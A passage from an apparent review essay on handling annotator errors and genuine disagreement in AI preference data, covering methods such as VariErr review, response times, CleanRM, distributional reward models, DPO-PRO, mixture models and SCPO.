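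Two of the items show how annotators' reasons can help tell a mislabel from a real disagreement. In one, the text says that the Jesuits made little effort to convert people in Asia, and the statement says they helped to convert them. One annotator marked the statement as following from the text and explained that the speaker doesn't understand. The item has no speaker, so the explanation may belong to another item. The annotator later rejected it, as did everyone else. In the other item, the text says that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement says they can cost as much as \$5. One annotator marked this as a contradiction and changed their mind on review, but two of the other three annotators found the reason sensible.

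Annotators stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations, or 89%. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the people who gave it stood by their explanation. By that definition, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors, or 15%. The paper also reports self-identified errors in 37.6% of items. That figure must include every item where someone failed to stand by an explanation, because 129 errors can't affect more than 26% of the 500 items.

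Roughly two thirds of the extra labels, meaning those beyond the first on each item, remained after the review. There were 378 before it and about 249 afterwards. This is close to the earlier estimate that between half and three quarters of divergent preference pairs reflect a real difference. The match may be a coincidence, since the task is different and the items came from a collection chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them.

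*VariErr* is also a rare test of the assumption behind robust losses, that a label the model gives low probability is probably wrong. The researchers ranked all 878 labels by several methods and counted how many of the top 100 were errors.

| Labels ranked first | Errors among the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
| Lowest average probability during training | 24 |
| Reasons that GPT-4 judged least sensible | 46 |
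| Fewest of the four annotators gave the label | 42 |
| Fewest approvals from the other annotators | 47 |

The model's probability did only a little better than chance. Of the 100 labels with the lowest probability, someone still stood by about 76, and at least 46 of those were on items with more than one valid answer. The model was small and trained on very little data, and GPT-4 had the advantage of being given the reasons, so a current model would probably do better. Model probability was more useful when combined with head counts. Using it to break ties between labels that the same number of annotators had given produced the best overall ranking of any method in the paper.

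Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the same data with two definitions of error. The odds of a label departing from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous items, though this is partly circular because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the labels. But the odds of an annotator giving a label they later rejected were about a third lower on ambiguous items.

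The main source of variation changed too. By the consensus standard, error rates varied more between items (standard deviation 0.74 on the log-odds scale) than between annotators (0.30). By the annotators' own standard, they varied widely between annotators (1.19) but hardly at all between items (0.05). With only four annotators, one unusually self-critical person could account for much of the variation between annotators.

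Chew and colleagues also propose a way to test whether a task has one right answer. They model the chance that one annotator approves another's label as depending on the item, the two annotators and how well that pair tends to agree. If approval varies mostly between items, it is reasonable to assume that the task has one right answer and some items are hard. If it varies mostly between people, and some of them consistently accept each other's reasoning, the task is better described as having several coherent readings. Preference researchers could use the same model if their annotators review each other's labels.

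### What review costs and where it fails

Each *VariErr* annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, for a total of 164 hours across all annotators. The second round averaged 28 seconds per judgment. At that pace, annotators reviewing only their own labels would need about eight hours for 1,000 labels, though preference labels would take longer because two long chatbot responses take more time to read than a sentence or two.

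The annotators were the paper's first author and graduate students in computational linguistics. Paid crowdworkers might approve their old answers just to finish the job. Workers who label in bad faith will also approve theirs, and workers who misread the guidelines will too unless the reviewer explains the rule first.

Review can also remove too much disagreement. The *VariErr* annotators saw everyone's reasons before judging their own, so some may have given way to the group. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after people reviewed their own labels. It reached 0.69 when the researchers kept only the explanations that at least two of the other three annotators approved. The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean the data was cleaner, because the other annotators had rejected 92 explanations for the "neither" label that their writers still supported. *Does AI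 Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) notes that agreement on video labels can rise because arbitrary variation was removed or because meaningful variation was lost. For preferences, it is safer to let people reconsider alone before they see anyone else's reasons.

Written reasons are useful even without a second round. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorted the explanations in *VariErr* and a similar dataset by type of reasoning, and found that annotators who reasoned the same way were highly likely to give the same label. In the necklace example, a dissenter's reason such as "it helps me decide" would suggest that they applied a different criterion, whereas "shorter is better" next to a vote for the long response would reveal a mistake. However, some people will invent a reason afterwards, so even a fluent explanation is weak evidence of why they chose a label.

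### Response times

Annotation software can record how long people take to choose, at almost no cost. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain both choices and their timing, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) places the boundaries at $+\frac12$ and $-\frac12$ and lets the evidence drift at a rate $v$ equal to the difference in the person's scores for the two responses. The standard results for this model are

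$$P(\text{first response}) = \sigma(v), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{time}] = \frac{\tanh(v/2)}{2v}.$$

The choice probability again follows the Bradley–Terry formula. The average decision time is longest, at 0.25, when the person is indifferent, and falls as the preference gets stronger. If everyone picks the short necklace answer 80% of the time, then $v = 1.39$ and the average time is 0.22. If people instead split into two camps with strong opposing preferences, say $v = 5$ and $v = -5$, the average time is 0.10. The two cases produce nearly the same labels, but people in the divided group decide more than twice as fast.

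Response times also carry information about how much people care, which labels lack. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) assumes that each annotator has their own drift, and it uses pooled times and choices to estimate the average drift, which corresponds to average utility. In the Pell Grant example, this could help reveal that the low-income minority has more at stake. *In-Context Reward Adaptation* proves that labels alone are not always enough to adapt a model to an unfamiliar annotator, and that adding response times solves this problem if the drift-diffusion model holds.

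*ResponseRank* (2025) reviews the evidence that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. But most of the theory behind this concerns the decision itself, and an annotator who has to read 356 words spends most of the time reading. People also differ in speed, and some take breaks. The biggest problem is that careless clicks are also fast, so a developer who treated speed as a sign of conviction would give extra weight to the annotators who paid least attention. Even in the ideal model, a person takes equally long on average whichever response they choose, so time can't show which of their labels was a mistake.

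### A small trusted set

A developer can also pay for careful labels on a small part of the dataset and use them to correct the rest, instead of examining each doubtful label. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for labels that mark a single response as good or bad. It estimates two flip rates for each response, one for a good response being marked bad and one for the reverse. It chooses the rates that make the corrected labels, together with a numerical representation of the text, most closely resemble the careful ones. The reward model then trains on a corrected loss much like rDPO's, but with separate flip rates for each response.

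Pan and colleagues took three existing datasets, set aside 5% of the labels as trusted, and flipped some of the others at rates that depended on the response. CleanRM explained more of the variation in the original labels than any of about 20 alternatives.

| Share of variation explained ($R^2$) | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
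| CleanRM's correction with one flip rate for all | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best method without trusted labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The trusted labels added between 0.02 and 0.06 to the best result without them. Several other methods beat CleanRM on every dataset by mean absolute error, another of the paper's measures. But CleanRM needed few trusted labels. On UltraFeedback with a 20% flip rate, its $R^2$ stayed above 0.47 with a fifth of the trusted set, or about 1% of the data.

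All the errors in this experiment were artificial, and the paper's own example shows what could go wrong with real ones. It describes two appropriate responses, one offering practical help and the other empathy. Pan and colleagues write that neither quality is always more important, but they suppose that the "true preference" favours the practical response and count annotators who value reassurance as a source of noise.

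Comparing labels with a trusted set can show which ones differ from those of the people who wrote it, but whether they are errors depends on who those people were. If one expert marks the short necklace answer as better, there is reason to treat the 20 dissenting labels as flipped. If the trusted set instead contains reviewed labels from many annotators, and they split 80–20, there is no reason to correct anything. Such a set costs more to label as the number of people per pair grows, and the correction has to preserve a split instead of restoring a single answer.

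### A procedure for a disputed pair

A pair is disputed when its labels conflict or the model gives one of them a low probability. The checks below start with the easiest, and counting votes comes last because a vote count doesn't show whether a label is a mistake or a minority view.

1. **Check the record.** Find out which instructions each annotator had and which response they saw first. If the conflicting labels answer different questions, as in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness collections, keep both and record the criterion with each. No one needs to reconsider anything.

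2. **Look at the annotator's other labels.** Failures on control pairs with an obvious answer point to carelessness or bad faith, and justify giving all of that person's labels less weight. A consistent pattern on similar pairs makes a slip unlikely, but leaves open a misread guideline.

3. **Ask the same person again.** Wait a few weeks, swap the positions of the responses, hide the earlier answer and ask for a reason. Include separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare". Someone who now presses a button probably had no firm preference, and their label should count as a tie or an abstention. Someone who switches sides may have slipped or may be undecided, and the next step can help to tell which.

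4. **Explain the criterion and show the person their own answers.** If they withdraw the original label, it was a mislabel and the developer can correct it. If they say that either answer would do, it was a weak preference. If they stand by it and their reason fits the criterion, the label is a considered preference, even if nobody else shares it.

5. **Ask new annotators.** Their labels estimate how many people hold each view, and their identities help to show who does. This tells the developer whether the pair is contested and how large the minority is. It doesn't reopen the question of whether the original label was a mistake.

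Majority labels need to go through steps 3 and 4 too. Otherwise, the review removes undecided people's labels only when they happened to side with the minority. In the population where 60 people prefer the short response and 40 have no preference, reviewing only the dissenting labels would turn an 80–20 split into unanimity.

No developer could do this for every pair. Ghafouri and colleagues say the same of their own diagnostics and suggest using small subsets of repeated items. A developer could take a random sample of pairs, add extra pairs whose labels the model gives low probability, and measure what share of the improbable labels are withdrawn by the annotators who gave them, separately for factual questions, matters of style and refusals. If people withdraw nearly all such labels on questions like the one about the South African president but only a fifth on questions like the one about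 necklaces, the developer has grounds for correcting the first kind and leaving the second alone.

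## Training methods that resist errors and keep disagreement

Even if a developer finds that most of the 20 necklace dissenters meant what they chose, a model trained on the labels with plain DPO would almost never write the long answer. Other methods estimate the disagreement as a separate quantity, fit different preferences for different groups, or deliberately train on labels that contradict the majority. Most of them need more information than one anonymous label per pair.

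### A spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which needs only ordinary labels. The reward model outputs a range of scores for each response instead of one score. In the simpler version the range is a normal distribution with mean $\mu(y)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_y$, and the loss on a label is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y_w)-\mu(y_l)}{\sqrt{\sigma_{y_w}^2+\sigma_{y_l}^2}}\right),$$

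where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to a row of evenly spaced scores.

Estimating the spread takes many comparisons, because a single pair with an 80–20 split only shows that the gap divided by the spread is 0.84. A large gap with wide distributions fits that split as well as a small gap with narrow ones. Across many comparisons, a mediocre response that everybody judges alike beats nearly every poor response and loses to nearly every excellent one. A polarizing response loses to some poor ones and beats some excellent ones, so its win rate depends less on the opponent's quality. The same is true of a response that annotators judge carelessly, perhaps because it is long, so a wide spread doesn't prove that people disagree.

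For a whole dataset, the method gives a measure of how much of the variation in scores the text explains:

$$r^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\operatorname{Var}[\mu(y)] + \operatorname{mean}[\sigma_y^2]}.$$

On Anthropic's data, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined, so the measure fell when the criterion was hidden. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same three sets. Since 0.53 is the combined value in one version and the harmlessness value in the other, it means little unless compared with other values from the same version.

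Learning a distribution made models trained on the combined labels safer on jailbreak prompts only when the researchers ranked responses by the first percentile of each distribution instead of the mean. With mean scores, the two distributional models preferred the harmful response on 31% and 32% of prompts, compared with 25% for the ordinary model. Using the first percentile reduced these figures to 20% and 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness fell by at most two points. The first percentile is low for any response that scores very badly under one of the hidden criteria, even if it scores well under the other.

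That is a sensible rule when one criterion is safety. For questions about religion, it would favour whatever answer nobody strongly dislikes.

### Learning from the strength of preferences

This kind of model did poorly when Zhang and colleagues tested it on real disagreement. It detected strongly divergent pairs with an AUROC of 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted annotators' choices only 53% and 57% of the time, respectively.

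Their own version uses all the labels on each pair, including how strong each annotator's preference was. It predicts a normal distribution for the difference between the two scores. Differences smaller than 0.5 count as ties, differences from 0.5 to 1.5 as slight preferences, and larger ones as significant preferences. Training fits the predicted share of each answer to the share of annotators who gave it.

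The extra answers make the spread much easier to learn. Both populations below would split 80–20 if the form forced a choice.

| Difference in scores | Ties | Significant preference for the majority's response | Significant preference for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.84, standard deviation 1 | 28% | 25% | 1% |
| Mean 2.52, standard deviation 3 | 9% | 63% | 9% |

On MultiPref, this model reached an AUROC of 0.615, compared with 0.458 for an ordinary reward model trained on majority votes, without losing accuracy in predicting preferences. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicts the distribution of 1-to-5 ratings reached 0.648. These are clear improvements, but a randomly chosen divergent pair still ranks below a randomly chosen other pair more than a third of the time.

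Such scores are more useful for finding pairs to inspect. Zhang and colleagues ranked the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, and read the 50 that looked most divisive. For 21 of them, some responses complied and others refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. Another 8 were underspecified. The researchers suggest removing such examples from training too, or handling them specially, though they tested only the detection.

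### Training on the share of votes

With several labels per pair, a developer can also give DPO the share of votes $q$ as its target. *DPO-PRO*, a method that Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, assumes that this share may be somewhat wrong and trains against the worst case within a set distance. Apart from a limit at 0 and 1, this is the same as adding a penalty to the DPO loss:

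$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;|m|.$$

The setting $\rho$ controls how much error the method allows for. The penalty grows with the size of the margin and is strongest on evenly split pairs. It is zero when the vote is unanimous.

If the model can fit freely, DPO-PRO with $\rho = 0.1$ gives the necklace pair a probability of 0.67, compared with 0.80 under plain DPO. Any pair split more closely than about 65–35 ends at exactly 0.5. At $\beta = 0.1$, plain DPO multiplies the odds that the finished model writes the short necklace answer by about a million, and DPO-PRO multiplies them by about 1,400. On a 60–40 pair, plain DPO multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by 58, while DPO-PRO leaves the reference model's odds unchanged.

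Kim and colleagues' method treats disagreement in nearly the opposite way from Dr. DPO, though both are meant to handle noisy preference data. They list human subjectivity as a source of noise, alongside inconsistency and errors by AI judges. Their method protects minorities because it doesn't assume that the minority's labels are the noisy ones.

The experiments are weaker evidence about human disagreement because the vote shares came from a reward model. The researchers then mixed in flipped preferences and measured how often a reward model scored the trained model's response higher than the one in the dataset.

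| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.008$ | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.1$ | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

According to the paper's text, DPO-PRO leads at every noise level on this kind of measure, but at 30% both alternatives beat it. It does lead at 60%, where most preferences are flipped, so every pair's share lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and favors the wrong response. At $\rho = 0.1$ the penalty would hold all of these pairs at even odds, so the model does better because it learns less from them.

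With a single label per pair, $q$ is 0 or 1, the penalty disappears, and DPO-PRO is plain DPO. To benefit from DPO-PRO, a developer needs several votes per pair, or an AI model's estimate of them.

Pan, Yu and colleagues did use human votes in *FGD-Align*, combining the MultiPref annotators' judgments into a soft target for DPO. The trained model separates contested pairs from agreed ones with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.75 for DPO on majority votes and about 0.55 for cDPO, but the starting model already scored 0.73. They tested on equal numbers of high-agreement and high-disagreement pairs, so the figures aren't comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues.

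FGD-Align is meant to preserve minority views, but its formulas favour the consensus. Suppose three of four annotators find response A clearly better, which the method codes as 0.9, and one finds B clearly better, coded as 0.1. The plain average is 0.7. The method estimates a consensus with the dissenter's weight set to zero, then ranks annotators by how close they are to that consensus. At the paper's settings, the dissenter ends up with about 7% of the weight instead of 25%, and the target is about 0.84.

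### A model for each type of person

A mixture model assumes that annotators belong to a few unobserved types, each with its own preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) fits one with EM-DPO, which alternates between estimating each annotator's type and training a model for each type. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this to moving from a single-winner election to a multi-winner one.

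RE-PO also alternates between two such steps, but it attributes an unusual annotator's choices to a high error rate, whereas a mixture can attribute them to a different preference. Suppose 80% of annotators are of a type that prefers the short response on pairs like the necklaces, 20% are of a type that prefers the long one, and both types choose the other response by mistake 5% of the time. After an annotator chooses the long response once, the probability that they belong to the minority type is 83%. After two such choices, it is 99%. An annotator who chooses the long response once and the short one four times almost certainly belongs to the majority and made one mistake. Mixtures can therefore separate mistakes from differences in preference in principle, provided each annotator labels several related pairs.

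The types may be impossible to recover from isolated comparisons. If half of a population ranks three responses A-B-C and the other half ranks them C-B-A, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if the halves rank them B-A-C and C-A-B, although everyone now puts A in the middle instead of B. One comparison per person can't distinguish these populations, but a ranking of all three responses from each person can. Chidambaram and colleagues call such ternary preferences a necessity in their paper's subtitle. Gölz and colleagues cite earlier proofs that mixtures of Bradley–Terry models can't always be identified from pairwise data.

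Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, object that EM adds complexity and comes without guarantees. They look for a single policy that maximizes the average reward across types. DPO misses this target because variation between people pulls vote shares towards one half. If $\Delta$ is the average difference in reward between two responses and $V$ is its variance across types, the share is approximately

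$$\sigma(\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\Delta)\,V.$$

For the necklaces, $\Delta = 1.39$ gives 80% when everyone is alike but only about 75% when $V = 1$. A corrected version of DPO accounts for this. Estimating $V$ requires pairs of labels linked to the same annotator. The idea is the same as asking someone twice, except that a model generalizes from one person's labels on different pairs, so nobody has to repeat a question. If everyone is equally erratic, $V$ is zero and the correction has no effect.

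Shirali and colleagues consider richer data, in which every type votes on every pair, and ask which losses lead to the policy with the highest average reward. They prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and leads to that policy must discard every pair on which the types disagree.

Unanimous votes are enough because they reflect how much people care. If $\Delta_u$ is the difference in reward between two responses for type $u$, the odds of a unanimous vote for the first rather than the second are $\exp(\sum_u \Delta_u)$. For example, suppose five types vote on whether the admissions chatbot should mention the Pell Grant. Four are mildly against it, with $\Delta_u = -0.6$, and one needs it badly, with $\Delta_u = 5$. Mentioning the grant has the higher average reward, and it wins 93% of unanimous votes but only 48% of individual votes.

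The drawback is that fewer than 2% of votes in this example are unanimous. The method also depends on people choosing more consistently when more is at stake. If instead all five types always know what they want and each slips 5% of the time, slips produce the unanimous votes, which overwhelmingly oppose the grant.

In an experiment with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, the unanimous-vote loss raised the policy's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%, and reward models' agreement from 89.6% to 93.9%. As a more practical alternative, Shirali and colleagues suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the models' scores and relabeling the data. This uses all the votes but requires extra training and storage for each type.

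### Protecting the worst-off group

Developers who have identified groups may want to protect the one that a shared policy serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, learn several reward models by EM and then train the policy to maximize the lowest expected reward:

$$\max_\pi \min_k \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_k(x,y)\big].$$

*MPO* (2025) describes the policy as giving priority to whichever reward is doing worst. In the Pell Grant example, this would give the low-income students' needs far more influence than a fifth of the labels would give them.

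Comparisons reveal only differences in a group's rewards, so they can't identify the worst-off group. Suppose one group scores A at 1 and B at 0, while another scores A at 0 and B at 3. Adding 5 to both of the second group's scores doesn't change its choices, but it makes the first group the worst off, so an objective that maximizes the worst-off group's reward picks A. If we add 5 to the first group's scores instead, the objective picks B. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards avoid this dependence on arbitrary constants.

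Another worst-group objective minimizes regret, the gap between what a group gets and the best it could have gotten. Adding a constant to all of a group's scores does not change this gap. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that Chidambaram and colleagues use such an objective to choose one policy after fitting annotator types.

Careless annotators are a more serious problem. According to *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, another approach, Group Robust Preference Optimization, minimizes the highest loss of any group. If one group always prefers the short necklace answer but picks the other by mistake 5% of the time, its loss can fall to 0.20. If a second group clicks at random, its loss can't fall below 0.69, and it reaches that minimum only when the model gives each response a probability of one half. If a single policy serves both groups,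 the objective therefore keeps every such pair at 50–50, however few annotators click at random.

A regret objective avoids this because random clickers have no favourite, so their regret is close to zero. It doesn't help with people who always pick the longer response without reading. Their labels look like a strong, stable preference, and the objective gives 1% of annotators as much influence as the other 99%. The same applies to people who misread the guidelines in the same way, and to a coordinated group labelling in bad faith. There appears to be no published test of worst-group training on such groups. Before the grouping starts, control pairs can help remove people who don't read the responses. A minimum group size limits how much a few of the others can affect training, though it also excludes small groups with real needs.

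### Keeping the labels that a general model gets wrong

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization* (SCPO), a June 2026 method, trains reward models for particular countries on the labels that a general (global) reward model gets wrong. It keeps only labels the global model gives a probability $s$ below a threshold, 0.5 by default.

SCPO then reduces the weight of the strongest disagreements:

$$W = \min\left(\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta},\,1\right).$$

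Here $\beta$ is a temperature for the weights. At $\beta = 1$, a label with $s = 0.2$ gets a weight of 0.25 and one with $s = 0.01$ gets 0.01. So labels that disagree mildly with the global model count most, and a considered preference that sharply contradicts it has little more influence than under a redescending loss. But the global model stays fixed, so training can't make a label look less and less probable.

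The researchers trained on PRISM labels from seven countries. The table shows average accuracy with a global reward model from OpenAssistant.

| Training | All of a country's labels | Labels that contradict the global model |
|---|---|---|
| None (the global model itself) | 58.6% | 0% by construction |
| All of the country's labels, equally weighted | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
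| Weights only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filter and weights | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The most interesting result came from the untuned combination, which predicted many more of the distinctive labels than ordinary fine-tuning did, with no loss of overall accuracy. The tuned version had the best overall score but learned hardly more of the distinctive labels than ordinary fine-tuning. Filtering without weights did worse than chance overall, because a model trained only on the global model's mistakes learns to contradict it even where the country agrees with it.

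With a larger global model, Tülu 3, the combination scored lower (61.4%) than ordinary fine-tuning (62.9%) or weights alone (63.0%). On GlobalOpinionQA, which compares a model's scores with national survey answers, SCPO raised the average match from 83.0% to 89.7%. The researchers chose the four countries in that average because SCPO had done well there on PRISM, and in one of them, Australia, the match got slightly worse. Some countries had little more than 20 participants, so with 15% held out for testing, a country's result could depend on three or four people.

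SCPO handles annotator errors only through its weights. The paper names such errors as one reason for strong disagreement and argues that real cultural differences become less likely as the disagreement grows. But the filter raises the share of errors among the labels it keeps. If a country shares the global preference on 80% of pairs and its annotators mislabel 5% of pairs, errors make up 17% of the labels that the filter keeps. The weights then reduce the influence of labels that contradict a confident global model, whether those labels are errors or sincere views.

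The global OpenAssistant model predicted only 59% of the countries' labels, so many of the contradictions may come from its mistakes rather than from culture. Asking a sample of the annotators to reconsider the labels the filter keeps would show how many they stand by.

### Averages, votes and consensus

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, by Ali, Zhao and colleagues, compares simpler ways of handling disagreement. The researchers had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate responses to gender-related prompts, with about three raters per response. Raters gave different scores on a five-point scale about 85% of the time. The researchers processed the toxicity ratings in five ways, trained seven models on each version with DPO, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' responses.

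The middle column below is derived from the size of the dataset and the rate of disagreement.

| Handling of disagreement | Approximate number of ratings for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | Up to 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's score | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only full agreement | 260 | −0.039 |

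Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal. But keeping every rating also provided at least three times as much data, and they don't report matching the dataset sizes for this comparison. Keeping only responses on which all raters agreed may have done badly mainly because so few qualified.

The result for averaging is better evidence, since averaging used about as many ratings as one rater's score and worked much better. Averaging preserves some information that a majority vote loses, such as whether the third rater was mildly or strongly opposed, and it cancels some rating mistakes. But it doesn't preserve disagreement, because a response rated 1 and 5 gets the same average as one rated 3 twice. Its success therefore suggests that several ratings give a better estimate of how toxic people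 find a response overall. We can't tell from a single toxicity score whether the dissenters were better off.

### When dissent should go

On a factual question, none of these methods gives the right result by itself. If 20 of 100 annotators say that Jacob Zuma is the South African president, a mixture might treat them as a separate group, and a worst-group objective might then give that group equal weight. The developer should look up the answer and correct the labels, including the majority's if they are wrong. The developer still has to judge which questions have a single answer, as with the two dates for Malaysia's independence.

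Bad faith is another good reason to discard labels, and methods that amplify minorities give people more incentive to misreport their preferences. Evidence of bad faith should come from how a person labels, not from how unpopular their choices are.

Unsafe requests are harder, because a safety policy may need to overrule the majority. Zhang and colleagues mention developers who want a model to refuse if anyone thinks complying is unsafe. This rule is very sensitive to errors. If annotators wrongly mark a harmless request as unsafe 5% of the time, a panel of four will block 19% of harmless requests, and a panel of ten will block 40%. Asking objectors to confirm their answers would remove many of these refusals. Collecting more labels can't determine how many needless refusals are acceptable for each harmful answer prevented, because that is a question of values.

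The other methods involve similar choices.

| Choice | What data can show | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a label as a slip | Whether the annotator withdraws it | How sure to be before correcting it |
| Maximize average reward | How much each type gains or loses, given linked labels and a model of choice | Whether everyone's gains count equally |
| Protect the worst-off group | Which groups have stable, distinct preferences | Which groups count, and how much others should give up for them |
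| Reduce the weight of strong dissent, as in SCPO | How much of it annotators stand by | Whether a sincere view can be too extreme to learn from |

Researchers often openly acknowledge these choices. Shirali and colleagues call aggregation a social and policy question and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. The SCPO paper presents its reduced weights as a safeguard against entrenching harmful content in the name of representation.

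Finally, some products need one consistent policy. Shirali and colleagues note that a developer may be unable to observe a user's type, or may value a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety above individual preferences. But a consistent policy doesn't have to be the one the majority prefers. An admissions chatbot that never learns a student's family income could mention the Pell Grant to everyone. Most students would have to skip a sentence they don't need, but low-income students would learn about a grant that could help them pay for college.
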